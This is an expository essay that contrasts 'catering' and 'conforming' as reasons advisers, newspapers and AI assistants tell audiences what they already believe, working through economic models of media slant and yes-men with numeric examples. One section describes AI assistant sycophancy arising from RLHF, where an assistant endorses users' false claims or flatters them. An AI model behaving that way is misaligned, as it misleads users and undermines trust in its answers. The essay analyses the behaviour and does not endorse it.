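# Catering to an audience's preferences versus conforming to appear competent

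## Two reasons to tell an audience what it already thinks

Advisers, journalists and AI assistants often slant what they say toward what their audience already believes. Economists have written about this habit since the 1990s, first in employees who agree with the boss and later in newspapers. Computer scientists now study a similar habit in AI systems, which they call sycophancy. Two explanations for it are easy to confuse. The audience may enjoy agreement and reward it for its own sake. Alternatively, the audience may want only accuracy but still reward agreement because it seems to show that the speaker knows the subject.

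Suppose a furniture chain plans to open twenty shops abroad and hires a consultant to review the plan. The chief executive thinks it has about an 80% chance of making money. The consultant's research suggests otherwise, because rents are high and few people in the new market buy this kind of furniture. But his report calls the market promising and puts the bad numbers in an appendix.

A consultant may endorse a chief executive's plan because she likes to hear that she is right. She proposed the plan and has defended it to her board, and he knows that criticizing it would upset her and lose him the next contract. *Catering* means slanting a message in this way because the listener gets direct satisfaction from hearing agreement.

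Now suppose the chief executive isn't vain. She would happily drop the plan if it were a bad one, and she wants the consultant to tell her if it is, but she can't tell a good consultant from a poor one. She has no time to redo his research, and the shops will need five years to show a profit or a loss, while she awards the next contract in the spring. She can judge him only by his report and her own opinion. Good consultants usually reach the right answer, and she thinks the right answer is probably yes, so a no will make her wonder whether he botched the work. He expects this and writes yes. This is *conforming*, which means slanting a message toward what the listener already believes because agreement makes the speaker look competent.

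The two reports could match word for word, and she would rehire the consultant in either case.

### The terms

The consultant is the *speaker*, who sends the message, and the chief executive is the *listener*, who hears, judges and rewards it. A newspaper and its readers are also speaker and listener, as are an AI assistant and its user. The listener's *prior* is the probability she gives to a claim before she hears the message, which here is 80%. The speaker's *quality* is the accuracy of his private information, which she cannot observe and must guess. *Feedback* is later evidence that shows her whether the message was true (some writers call this revealing the ground truth). Here it is the shops' accounts, which arrive too late to affect the next contract.

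*Slant* is the gap between what the speaker's evidence shows and what he reports. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model a newspaper that receives data *d* and prints *n = d + s*, where *s* is the slant. A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. In their example, the unemployment rate rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, and two newspapers give readers opposite impressions of it using only accurate facts. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the rate the rise started from. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", quotes a cheerful stock market strategist and gives the small rise without the level.

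Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of the economic theory, separate two ways of telling an audience what it already thinks. Distortion means reporting something other than what one found, or needlessly leaving it out. Filtering means choosing which of many facts to print, or reducing them all to a verdict such as an election endorsement. Distortion can never make a report more useful to its reader. Some filtering is unavoidable, though, and a sensible reader may well want a like-minded outlet to do it. A voter who would back the right-wing party only in unusual circumstances learns most from a newspaper that endorses that party only in unusual circumstances. Gentzkow and colleagues call this motive delegation. It can explain why people who don't especially enjoy being agreed with choose a like-minded outlet, but not why they would want a distorted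 report.

### What the listener wants

In the catering account, listeners value agreement itself. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed, so someone who thinks corporate executives are crooks would rather read about their indictments than their achievements. Other things equal, these readers also dislike blatant slanting, so they trade off accuracy against the pleasure of confirmation. The source of this pleasure is a fairly open question. Gentzkow and colleagues, who call it psychological utility, suggest that confirming news may flatter people's self-image or save them the effort of changing their minds.

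In the conforming account, the listener values only accuracy. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an article on research by two of the same economists, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, illustrates her reasoning with a news outlet that reports a sighting of Elvis in Central Park. Readers will reasonably conclude that the outlet had bad information, bad judgment, or some purpose other than telling the truth. Anyone who is unsure how reliable a source is ought to think less of it when it reports something very improbable, and this holds, more weakly, for claims that are only somewhat improbable. Unfortunately, this gives a source with true but surprising news a reason to withhold it.

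An older version of the idea appears in Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), which studies firms where a supervisor has to judge a worker's performance subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the set-up. A boss needs an estimate of some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and the harder an employee works, the better his estimate will be. The boss also has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more than these two figures, she can only reward him for coming close to hers. She does this to make him work, not because she enjoys flattery, but it also gives him a reason to guess what she thinks and report that.

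Economists call the general setting *reputational cheap talk*. The speaker wants to seem well informed, and the talk is "cheap" because sending a message does not directly make the speaker better or worse off.

It is usually hard to tell which of the two accounts fits a real audience. Chicago Booth cites a survey in which nearly 30 percent of conservatives, but less than 15 percent of liberals, thought they could believe all or most of what Fox reported. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. The article offers this as support for the reputation account, but the survey also fits the other account, because people who watch a channel because they enjoy it may also tell a pollster that they believe it.

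### Why the motive matters

If the consultant is catering, the chief executive gets the mixture of information and comfort she wants to pay for. She may still be making a mistake, and other people may be harmed, such as her shareholders or, when the product is political news, the rest of the electorate. Whether she is worse off herself depends on whether comfort counts as a benefit. By her own standards it does. Gentzkow and colleagues leave that pleasure out of their measure of consumer welfare and consider only how well people's decisions turn out, and by that measure comforting news can do harm.

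Conforming is odder than catering because it can leave both the consultant and his client worse off than honest reporting would. The client wanted the truth and did not get it. The consultant gains less because she knows that consultants shade their reports, so she discounts a favorable one, and a report she has to discount is worth less to her. In the version that Gentzkow and colleagues analyze, this kind of slant always hurts consumers and can also reduce the news firm's profits. If someone forced ordinary firms, those without first-rate information, to report honestly, their news would immediately be worth more and attract more readers. Their reputations might gain or suffer, but if first-rate firms are rare enough, the extra readers matter more than any harm to their reputations, and profits rise.

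A promise to be honest would not solve the consultant's problem, because she has no way to hold him to it. Once she expects an honest report, a yes raises her opinion of him more than a no does, so he is again tempted to say yes when he believes the answer is no.

The two motives also call for different remedies. If the shops' accounts came in before the spring, a consultant who conforms to appear competent would have a good reason to stop, since being wrong would now damage the reputation he is trying to protect. Early accounts would do much less if the chief executive is paying for agreement because she enjoys it. A course in taking criticism might help her then, but it would be wasted on her if she already wants the truth and merely cannot recognize it.

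### Three look-alikes

Agreement has other causes, and it is worth setting three of them aside.

The speaker may have learned something from the listener. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that an instruction carries information, which a sensible subordinate cannot ignore even when his own evidence contradicts it. If the chief executive has run furniture shops for thirty years, her optimism is evidence about the plan. A consultant who becomes more hopeful after talking to her, and says so, is reporting what he now believes without slanting it.

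A speaker may also want to seem unbiased, or to seem to be on the listener's side. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who is not racist and concludes that affirmative action is a poor policy. She recommends it anyway, because opposing it would make the policy maker suspect her of racism. She is worried about seeming biased rather than incompetent, so she avoids saying what a biased adviser would say, whatever the policy maker's prior. In Morris's model, the suspect recommendation damages her reputation even when events prove it right.

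Finally, a speaker may just want a proposal accepted. In the model of Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, an adviser gains nothing if the client decides to do nothing, so he sometimes recommends the project that will look good enough to get approval when he knows that another would serve them both better. Nobody doubts his ability or his values. (The word "pandering" is a trap for anyone reading in this area. Che and colleagues use it for this behavior, while Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, use it for leaning toward a judge's prior in order to pass as an expert.)

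### AI assistants

People called *raters* play most of the listener's part in training an AI assistant. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. Finally, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model the assistant started as. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The "feedback" is the raters' opinion, not later evidence about what was true. Commercial practice is more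 complicated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted set of reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them, and one update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

*Sycophancy* is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the evidence supports. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) focuses on the case that is easiest to define, in which a user states or implies something false and the assistant endorses it. It excludes errors the assistant would make whatever the user believed, since those reflect a lack of ability. This definition can't be applied when nobody knows the right answer. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from Atwell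 and colleagues (2025), in which an assistant is sycophantic to the extent that it moves further toward the user's position than someone reasoning correctly from the same evidence would. Under this definition, an assistant can honestly learn from the user without being sycophantic.

Sycophancy covers more than false claims. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behavior by whether it concerns the user's position (endorsing a wrong sum) or the user as a person (gushing over their intelligence). They also surveyed 106 researchers, nearly all of whom thought sycophancy was a significant problem, though they disagreed considerably about which behaviors count. The distinction between positions and people is useful here because an assistant can look well informed by agreeing with a claim, but it is harder to see how soothing someone's hurt feelings would have that effect. That sort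 of sycophancy therefore seems a more natural fit for catering.

In ordinary English, a sycophant wants something. Ye and colleagues drop this part of the meaning and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because researchers can seldom observe intent. Although catering and conforming are both motives, the distinction between them still applies to AI, because it depends on why the listener rewards agreement, and raters have reasons for their choices. One rater may prefer an agreeable answer because it is nicer to read. Another may be trying hard to pick the correct answer but, unable to check it, choose the one that matches what he already thought. Hörner and Onuchic model the second kind of rater. Their judge compares two chatbots, only one of which has access to the information needed to answer, and cares only about finding out which one it is.

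## How slant arises when the audience enjoys agreement

*The Market for News*, by Mullainathan and Shleifer, gives the standard account of catering, a simple model of what a profit-seeking newspaper will print for readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. The model makes some odd predictions about what should have no effect on slant, and these help distinguish catering from conforming.

### The reader and the newspaper

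Readers care about a quantity *t*, such as the state of the economy. Its true value varies around an average of zero, but readers think it varies around some other number, *b*. This prior is a best guess at a number, whereas the chief executive's was the probability of a yes. Suppose *t* is the yearly percentage change in burglaries in a town. Burglary has no long-run trend, but the townspeople are sure it is getting worse and expect a rise of 8 percent, so *b* = 8.

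The newspaper does not observe *t* either. It has data *d*, which equal *t* plus random error. These might be the police figures, which miss unreported burglaries. As before, the newspaper prints *n = d + s*, where *s* is the slant.

A reader who wants only information gets this much satisfaction from buying the paper:

*U = ū − χs² − P*

Here *ū* is the value of having a newspaper at all, *P* is its price, and *χ* (chi) is the strength of the reader's dislike of slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer say this reader dislikes slanted news because it takes time and effort to decode. Someone who reads "Turnaround in Sight" has to look elsewhere for the unemployment rate. A newspaper gains nothing by slanting the news for readers like this, so it prints the data as it found them, whether or not it has a competitor.

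Readers who enjoy agreement have one more term:

*U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P*

The new term grows with the distance between what people read and what they already believed, and *φ* (phi) measures how strongly they like having their beliefs confirmed. Because the model squares both the slant and the disagreement, large amounts of either matter disproportionately more than small ones. A person who doesn't buy the paper gets zero.

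The newspaper announces its slanting policy and price before it sees the data, and people then decide whether to buy. Mullainathan and Shleifer defend this assumption as a crude picture of the long run, in which regular readers get a sense of how much they enjoy a paper.

### How much slant pays

A newspaper with no competitor can charge its readers everything the paper is worth to them, so it makes the most money by pleasing them as much as possible. Whatever the data turn out to be, it should choose the slant that minimizes the reader's total annoyance, *χs² + φ(d + s − b)²*. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero, and dividing by two, gives

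*χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0*

which rearranges to

*s = [φ / (χ + φ)] × (b − d)*

So the newspaper prints a weighted average of what readers believe and what the data show. It shifts its report from the data toward the belief by a fixed fraction of the gap between them, equal to the confirmation weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

Suppose that *χ* is 3 and *φ* is 1, and that the police figures show no change in burglary. The gap is 8 and the fraction is one quarter, so the slant is 2. The paper leaves its readers with the impression of a 2 percent rise, perhaps by leading with the two neighborhoods where burglary went up. Here is how annoyed they would be at other levels of slant:

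| Slant | Annoyance from slant | Annoyance from disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| 3 | 27 | 25 | 52 |
| 8 | 192 | 0 | 192 |

With these weights, a paper that told readers exactly what they already thought would annoy them three times as much as one that told them the truth. If the weights were reversed, the best slant would be 6.

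Catering can also mean understating the news. If the police figures showed a rise of 12 percent, the same newspaper would report 11. It would even slant the news for readers whose expectations were right on average. If they expected no change and burglary rose by 8 percent, the paper would report 6, because people with this taste dislike changing their minds, however sensible their original opinion was.

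In this example, the data still carry three quarters of the weight in the story, so whoever supplies them has some power over what is reported. Mullainathan and Shleifer treat this as a theory of spin. A politician who first announces that a Chinese spy has been caught at Los Alamos can get the press to discuss Chinese espionage when it might otherwise have discussed incompetence at the Department of Energy.

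### What competition does

Suppose the town has a second newspaper with the same police figures. If all the readers share a belief, each paper has to please them at least as much as its rival does or it will sell nothing. Both therefore choose the slant that a monopolist would have chosen, then undercut each other until the price reaches zero (printing is free in the model). Adding more newspapers would change neither the slant nor the price. A paper that printed the police figures without slant would be at a disadvantage, since its readers' annoyance would be 64 instead of 48.

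Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this outcome on subjects where most of a country agrees, such as the character of a foreign government or the prosecution of people the public dislikes. The furniture chain's chief executive is an audience of one, so the same reasoning applies to her. If she enjoys agreement, asking several consultants to bid for the work will lower the price she pays, but the one she hires will still agree with her.

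The outcome changes when readers disagree with each other. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1. A single newspaper will slant toward the middle, as long as the readers at the edges are close enough to keep reading it. Two newspapers will slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, positions more extreme than any reader's, rather than toward the middle of each half of the readership. When the data show zero, the papers print −0.75 and 0.75, although even the most extreme readers would most like −0.5 and 0.5.

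They do this to keep prices up. Two similar newspapers have to compete on price, but two very different ones can each charge more because few readers would consider switching. In this example both papers charge 3. If the left-hand paper moved from −1.5 to −1 while its rival stayed put, its share of readers would rise from 50 to about 54 percent, but its price would fall to about 2.7 and it would make slightly less money. An owner of both newspapers would still offer each side its own paper, but would have no reason to go beyond what the most extreme readers believe. Because competing papers can go beyond their readers' beliefs, it is risky to infer an audience's opinions from the newspaper it buys.

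This result depends on the papers charging their readers. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a similar model by Gabszewicz and colleagues in which newspapers also earn money from advertisers. In that model, the papers' positions are closer together and the papers may be free. The general idea has some historical support, though. At the start of the twentieth century, many American cities had several competing dailies, often with open party loyalties. Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, describes research by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson which found that these papers took different political positions partly to reduce competition for readers and advertisers.

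Polarized newspapers have one advantage for what Mullainathan and Shleifer call a "conscientious reader," who reads everything. In their model, papers slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. If one paper omits the facts that hurt the president and the other omits the facts that help him, she gets all of them by reading both. Their example is the Monica Lewinsky affair, in which the left-wing press printed whatever excused President Clinton and the right-wing press printed whatever incriminated him. When the public agrees, both papers slant the same way by the same amount, and the second is useless to her. Competition therefore helps her only when readers disagree.

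Even then she may not recover the whole truth. In the example above, suppose the data come in at 3, well beyond what either paper is slanting toward. Both papers now understate the news, one reporting 0.75 and the other 2.25. The less slanted paper prints every fact the other does, so her estimate after reading both is still only 2.25.

Readers who follow outlets on both sides may be rare. In *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) compare a public that sorts itself by outlet to a jury in which half the members hear only the prosecution and the other half only the defense. However, Shleifer cites a 2011 study by the same two economists that found surprisingly little sorting online. The average conservative's news diet was about as conservative as USA Today's website, and the average liberal's was about as liberal as CNN's.

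### Feedback and uncertainty

The newspaper would slant the burglary story by the same amount whether a thorough survey was certain to contradict it a month later or readers would never learn what really happened. The slant formula contains only the belief, the data and the two weights, not the truth, *t*, or the chance that readers will discover it. Readers in this model don't act on the news, for instance by buying better locks, so they can't regret having believed it. They also aren't trying to work out whether the newspaper is any good.

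Gentzkow and Shapiro make the same point with a left-wing outlet that ignores evidence of corruption by a Democratic politician. A competitor publishes the evidence and points out the omission. If people use the outlet to avoid hearing such things, they will be willing to pay as much for it as before. Gentzkow and Shapiro think this fairly describes news that people consume partly as entertainment. Listeners to Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, did not expect him to dwell on Republicans' misdeeds, so an exposé of his one-sidedness might not have hurt him.

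The model covers a single round and holds *b* fixed, so it leaves out ways that feedback could still matter. Townspeople who learn that burglary was flat this year may expect a smaller rise next year, and a smaller gap means less slant.

Mullainathan and Shleifer note that the newspaper, rather than its readers, could bear the cost of slanting (*χ*), for example through damage to its reputation, and that their results would be the same. But if *χ* partly reflects reputation, a greater chance of exposure could raise it and so reduce slant. I think it is better to keep reputation out of *χ* when using the model as a diagnosis, because including it would bring the conforming account into the model.

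Real newspapers do sometimes respond to exposure. In the nineteenth-century Crédit Mobilier scandal, over bribes to mainly Republican congressmen, Republican papers at first called the accusations lies but eventually reported as many of the key facts as Democratic papers did. Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute the change to editors' worries about their credibility, since they expected some of their readers to learn the truth anyway. Readers' taste for confirmation can't easily account for the change on its own.

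The slant formula also leaves out the newspaper's own uncertainty. Suppose the police become careless and their figures track the true burglary rate much less closely. For any given figure, the paper still closes a quarter of the gap. Two editors with the same figure would print the same story, even if one had far better sources. This is a little surprising, since one might expect the editor with worse sources to defer more to what the town believes.

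Poor data do affect the price. The most that a monopolist can charge readers who share a belief is

*P = ū − [χφ / (χ + φ)] × (b² + v)*

where *v* is the variance of the data, including the part that comes from error. Noisy figures land far from readers' beliefs more often, and readers will pay less for a paper that keeps surprising them. (The slants are also larger on average, because the gaps are, but they are the same fraction of the gap.) If *ū* is too low to cover this loss, no slanting policy will get people to read the paper at all.

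### Is there really a taste for confirmation?

One objection is that Mullainathan and Shleifer assume the taste for agreement that produces their results. Shleifer concedes in his 2015 article that they "simply assume" it, and he calls the rival assumption "perhaps more plausible". That rival assumption underlies conforming, which Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) apply to news in *Media Bias and Reputation*.

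The psychological research that Mullainathan and Shleifer cite doesn't settle whether audiences enjoy agreement. Much of it shows that people remember evidence better when it fits their beliefs and find it less credible when it doesn't. Someone who finds a report less credible has a reason to avoid it even if he takes no pleasure in being agreed with.

Shleifer describes a 2010 study in which Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the slant of American newspapers by how often they used phrases typical of one party in Congress. In 2005, for example, Democrats were more likely to talk about the "war in Iraq" and Republicans about the "war on terror". The newspapers' language tended to match their readers' politics, and once the economists accounted for the readers, it made no difference who owned the paper. This is good evidence that slant comes from demand, but it does little to explain the demand,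 because a reader who enjoys agreement and a reader who mistakes it for accuracy will buy the same newspaper.

The best way to tell whether people enjoy agreement or care only about accuracy is to look for those who stay with a source after coming to think it less accurate. Someone who cared only about accuracy would lose interest. In experiments with American voters, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, found that people trusted a newspaper's accuracy less after learning that it had reported selectively. But their demand for it clearly fell only when the selection went against their own side. Selective reporting in their favor did not noticeably raise demand either, as one would expect if they both disliked slant and enjoyed agreement.

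## How slant arises when agreement looks like competence

A listener who wants only the truth may still get slanted reports if she has to judge how good the speaker is. Readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model make no such judgment about the newspaper.

### Pay for matching the boss

In Prendergast's model of yes-men, a boss can check an employee's estimate only against her own rougher one, so she pays him for coming close to hers. As long as he doesn't know whether her estimate is too high or too low, he can do no better than to work out the right answer and report it. Once he gets a hint of what she thinks, he can do better by slanting his report toward her view.

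Suppose the furniture chain's chief executive asks an employee how large the new shops should be. His research suggests 2,000 square meters, but over lunch she speaks warmly of a shop with 3,000. Suppose also that the error in his research has a variance of 1 (the units don't matter), the error in her own estimate has a variance of 4, and the difference between her remark and her estimate has a variance of 5. He should weight each clue in inverse proportion to its variance. As a clue to the right size, the remark has a variance of 4 + 5 = 9 and his research has a variance of 1, so an honest employee would give the remark a tenth of the total weight and report 2,100. As a clue to her estimate, the remark has a variance of 5, but so does his research (1 + 4), so if he wants to match her, he should weight the two equally and report 2,500.

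Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses don't act as this model implies they should. In the model, a boss should hide her opinion until the last moment and stop her employees from comparing notes, since otherwise her pay scheme no longer rewards work. But real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, perhaps to show who is in charge, or perhaps because their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them.

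Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that it will tend to centralize decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the trade-off, showing that a firm can get both hard work and honest reports with a well-designed contract.

The consultant's problem differs a little from the employee's, because he already knows his client's opinion and she is trying to find out how good he is. Gentzkow and Shapiro analyze this case for a news outlet and its readers, but their model fits a consultant just as well.

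### Why a yes looks better than a no

The plan will either make or lose money, and the client's prior probability that it will make money is *θ*. The consultant is one of two types. A high-quality consultant always knows the truth and reports it. A normal one does research that points to yes or no and is right with probability *π*, but he can report either answer. Only the consultant knows his type. After hearing his report, the client learns the truth with probability *μ*, the chance of feedback, and then judges his quality. He wants her opinion of him to be as high as possible because his future business depends on it.

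Suppose the chief executive's board has talked her down from 80 percent to 70, so *θ* = 0.7. A normal consultant is right 80 percent of the time, so *π* = 0.8, and she thinks there is an even chance that hers is a high-quality one. He shares her prior, and his payoff is simply the probability she ends up giving to his being high-quality. (At her original 80 percent, a no from a normal consultant would have left her exactly undecided. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that *θ* is below *π*, so that his evidence is always worth following.)

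Imagine first that everyone is honest, and consider 100 plans like this one, of which 70 are good. High-quality consultants say yes to all 70. Normal consultants say yes to 56 of the good plans, and also to 6 of the 30 bad ones, which makes 62. They say no to the other 38. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her consultant is high-quality is

*after a yes: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 0.53*

*after a no: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 0.44*

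She started at 0.5, so agreement has raised her opinion of him and disagreement has lowered it. Because most plans are good, a normal consultant has more chances to be wrong about a good plan than a bad one, and he makes 14 mistaken noes for every 6 mistaken yeses. A no is therefore more likely than a yes to be a mistake, so she isn't being vain or closed-minded when she thinks less of him for disagreeing.

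People do seem to judge sources roughly this way. Lord, Ross and Lepper found in a 1979 experiment that people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results supported what they already believed. Koehler found in 1993 that scientists judge experiments in much the same way. A preference for having one's beliefs confirmed could also explain these results.

### How often the speaker misreports

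If the client will never learn the truth, normal consultants won't keep reporting honestly. A normal consultant whose research points to no gets a rating of 0.44 for reporting it and 0.53 for saying yes, so he says yes. But normal consultants can't all say yes every time, because then only high-quality consultants would ever say no, and a no would prove that a consultant was high-quality. Everyone would then want to say no.

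The outcome is stable when normal consultants change just enough of their noes to yeses for both reports to earn the same rating. This happens when they say yes as often as high-quality consultants do, 70 times in 100. Honest reporting would give only 62 yeses, so they have to change 8 of their 38 noes, or about 21 percent.

The general formula works the same way. The shortfall in yeses is

*θ − [θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)] = (2θ − 1)(1 − π)*

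and the research points to no with probability *θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π*. Dividing the first by the second gives the proportion of contrary findings that a normal speaker misreports:

*(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = 0.08 / 0.38 = 0.21*

A client with no opinion (*θ* = 0.5) gets honest reports. The consultant misreports 9 percent of his contrary findings when *θ* is 0.6 and 29 percent when it is 0.75. He is more honest when his research is better: if he were right 90 percent of the time instead of 80, the misreporting rate at *θ* = 0.7 would fall from 21 percent to 12. In the catering model, the quality of the newspaper's data made no difference to how it treated a given figure.

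The formula doesn't include the proportion of high-quality consultants, so even a small chance of meeting one makes the others slant their reports.

The no-feedback case has several equilibria, including one in which normal consultants ignore their research and say yes at random 70 percent of the time. The formula describes the most informative equilibrium. Gentzkow and Shapiro focus on it because any chance of feedback, however small, leaves only one equilibrium, which approaches the one in the formula as that chance shrinks to zero.

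Oddly, agreeing with the client no longer raises her rating of the consultant in this outcome. She knows how normal consultants behave, so she rates hers at 0.5 whatever he reports. He still can't go back to honest reporting, because she would then go back to rating him higher for a yes.

### What feedback changes

Now suppose the shops' accounts might arrive before she awards the next contract. A high-quality consultant is never wrong, so if the accounts contradict the report, she knows that hers is a normal one and his rating falls to zero. If they confirm it, and she expects honest reports, his rating rises to

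*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56*

A normal consultant whose research points to no still thinks there is some chance that the plan is good. That chance is 0.14 / 0.38, or 37 percent, which leaves 63 percent for the plan being bad. So if the accounts arrive, he can expect 0.37 × 0.56 = 0.20 from saying yes and 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35 from saying no. Here are his expected ratings to three decimal places:

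| His report | If no accounts arrive | If accounts arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (false to his research) | 0.530 | 0.205 |
| No (true to his research) | 0.441 | 0.351 |
| Advantage of yes | +0.089 | −0.146 |

Lying gains him 0.089 when the accounts don't arrive and costs him 0.146 when they do. He breaks even when *(1 − μ) × 0.089 = μ × 0.146*, which gives

*μ = 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.146) = 0.38*

Once the chance of feedback is at least about 38 percent, he reports honestly. Below that, he misreports just often enough to make himself indifferent between the two reports:

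| Chance of feedback | Contrary findings misreported |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 38% or more | none |

Gentzkow and Shapiro prove the general result in Proposition 1. Their model has a single equilibrium, in which a normal speaker always reports honestly when his evidence agrees with the listener's prior and sometimes misreports it when it doesn't. The stronger her prior, the more he misreports. He misreports less as feedback becomes more likely, and stops altogether once its probability passes a threshold below one. He also becomes honest as his information approaches perfection.

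The 38 percent threshold depends on the example's assumptions. A consultant who started out neutral about the plan would be 80 percent sure that no was the right answer, rather than 63 percent. The accounts would then be more likely to contradict a false yes, so a 21 percent chance of them would be enough to make him answer honestly. If high-quality consultants were very rare, the threshold would be about 51 percent.

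### Who loses

If the client relied only on her prior, she would make the right decision 70 percent of the time. An honest normal consultant would raise this to 80 percent, but one who misreports 21 percent of his contrary findings raises it to only about 78 percent, so she loses roughly a fifth of the improvement he could have provided.

Slanting loses a lot of information and raises a normal consultant's rating very little. With no feedback, his average rating would be 0.496 if everyone were honest, and slanting raises it to 0.500. That gain is taken from high-quality consultants, whose average falls from 0.504 to 0.500.

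In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this imbalance is why requiring a firm to report honestly can benefit the firm as well as its customers. When high-quality firms are rare, no report can change a firm's reputation much, so the firm has little to lose by being honest.

### Why rivals help, and when they don't

Competition for readers who all agree doesn't reduce slant in the catering model, but it can in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, because rival outlets give readers feedback on a report's accuracy. After one outlet reports a scoop, the others learn the truth for certain and report it, because they want good reputations too. The more of these outlets there are, the more likely any given reader is to see one of their reports.

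Suppose a newspaper faces the same numbers as the consultant, and its readers have a 10 percent chance of learning the truth for themselves. Without rivals, the newspaper misreports 17 percent of contrary findings. It becomes honest once the total chance of readers learning the truth reaches 38 percent. Rivals raise the chance to that level when a reader has about a 31 percent chance of seeing one of their reports (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.31 = 0.38).

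If one owner holds all the outlets, their number makes no difference. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that such outlets are either all high-quality or all normal. A contradiction between two of them would reveal that they are all normal, so the later outlets confirm the scoop whether or not it was true, and the first newspaper keeps misreporting 17 percent. The result could change if one owner's outlets differed in quality.

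Rivals who simply want to hurt each other are harder to predict. A rival's correction may be a lie if readers can't check it, but if they can check it and producing it takes a lot of work, spite may motivate the rival to do that work.

The model allows several outcomes when readers disagree with each other. Suppose half of them put the chance of some claim at 70 percent and half at 30. An outlet with equal numbers of each will be honest, because without feedback any report that impresses one half will disappoint the other half just as much. Two outlets may instead each attract one half, and then each slants toward its own readers. In a third outcome, everyone reads the same honest outlet. With enough feedback, even outlets with one-sided readerships become honest.

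All this depends on rivals who speak afterward and know more. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, consider experts who report at the same time and whose errors are unrelated. They find that each behaves as he would alone, even if he wants to outshine the others, provided that his payoff is an average over how able he and the others might turn out to be. (This excludes a market where the expert with the best reputation takes everything.) So hiring three consultants at once would do little to make their advice more honest if none of them ever saw the accounts.

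Competition can make slant worse. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that competing for promotion can turn employees into yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior and little information comes in later. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, find that two experts with equal reputations can both be honest, but that an expert who starts with a better reputation may deliberately misreport to make the two harder to compare and so keep the advantage.

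### Evidence from forecasts and newsrooms

If feedback restrains slant, forecasters whose predictions are tested within days should be fairly honest. Gentzkow and Shapiro's first example is weather forecasting. Most people would distrust a forecast of July snow in New Mexico, but a forecaster who expects it has little reason to hide it, because everyone will see the next day whether it snowed. Studies by Murphy and Winkler found that when forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of rain or snow, it fell about 20 percent of the time. But people plan around the weather and have little reason to want a comforting forecast, so this example doesn't tell us much about catering.

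Sports predictions are a better case because fans care a great deal and most have little at stake. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the New York Times sports editors' picks for professional football games from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. If the editors were pleasing local fans, they should have favored the Giants and the Jets. They picked the Giants more often than an average team and the Jets less often, and showed no overall favoritism toward the two. Six experts in the Boston Globe favored the local Patriots more than the average team, though they favored some other teams more.

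I don't think this evidence is very strong. The football data come from two newspapers, and the Boston result leans slightly the other way. More importantly, neither the weather nor the football studies include a comparison with slow feedback. To show that feedback was responsible, we would want to see the same editors slant their opinions on something readers could never check.

Forecasts of company earnings come closer to such a comparison, because analysts make them at different times before the true figure is announced. Several studies found that these forecasts become less biased as the announcement approaches, and Lim (2001) found more optimism about small companies and those with volatile earnings, where a bad forecast is harder to spot. Lim, however, argued that analysts flatter companies to get information from them, a motive unrelated to what investors believe.

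Gentzkow and Shapiro studied competition by measuring how evenly local television stations in 58 American markets divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore in the month before the 2000 election. Coverage was more even in markets with more local news broadcasts. One additional broadcaster was associated with a drop of about a third of a standard deviation in their measure of imbalance, and adjusting for region, population and income barely changed this. This is only a correlation, however, and a station that gives both candidates equal time can still mislead its viewers about each of them.

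### Honesty by degrees

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the consultant is completely honest if the evaluator is certain to receive feedback about the truth. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this result usually fails when evidence varies in strength by degrees. In their model, the expert still has a reason to misreport even though the evaluator always learns the truth. The basic version assumes that the expert doesn't know his own ability.

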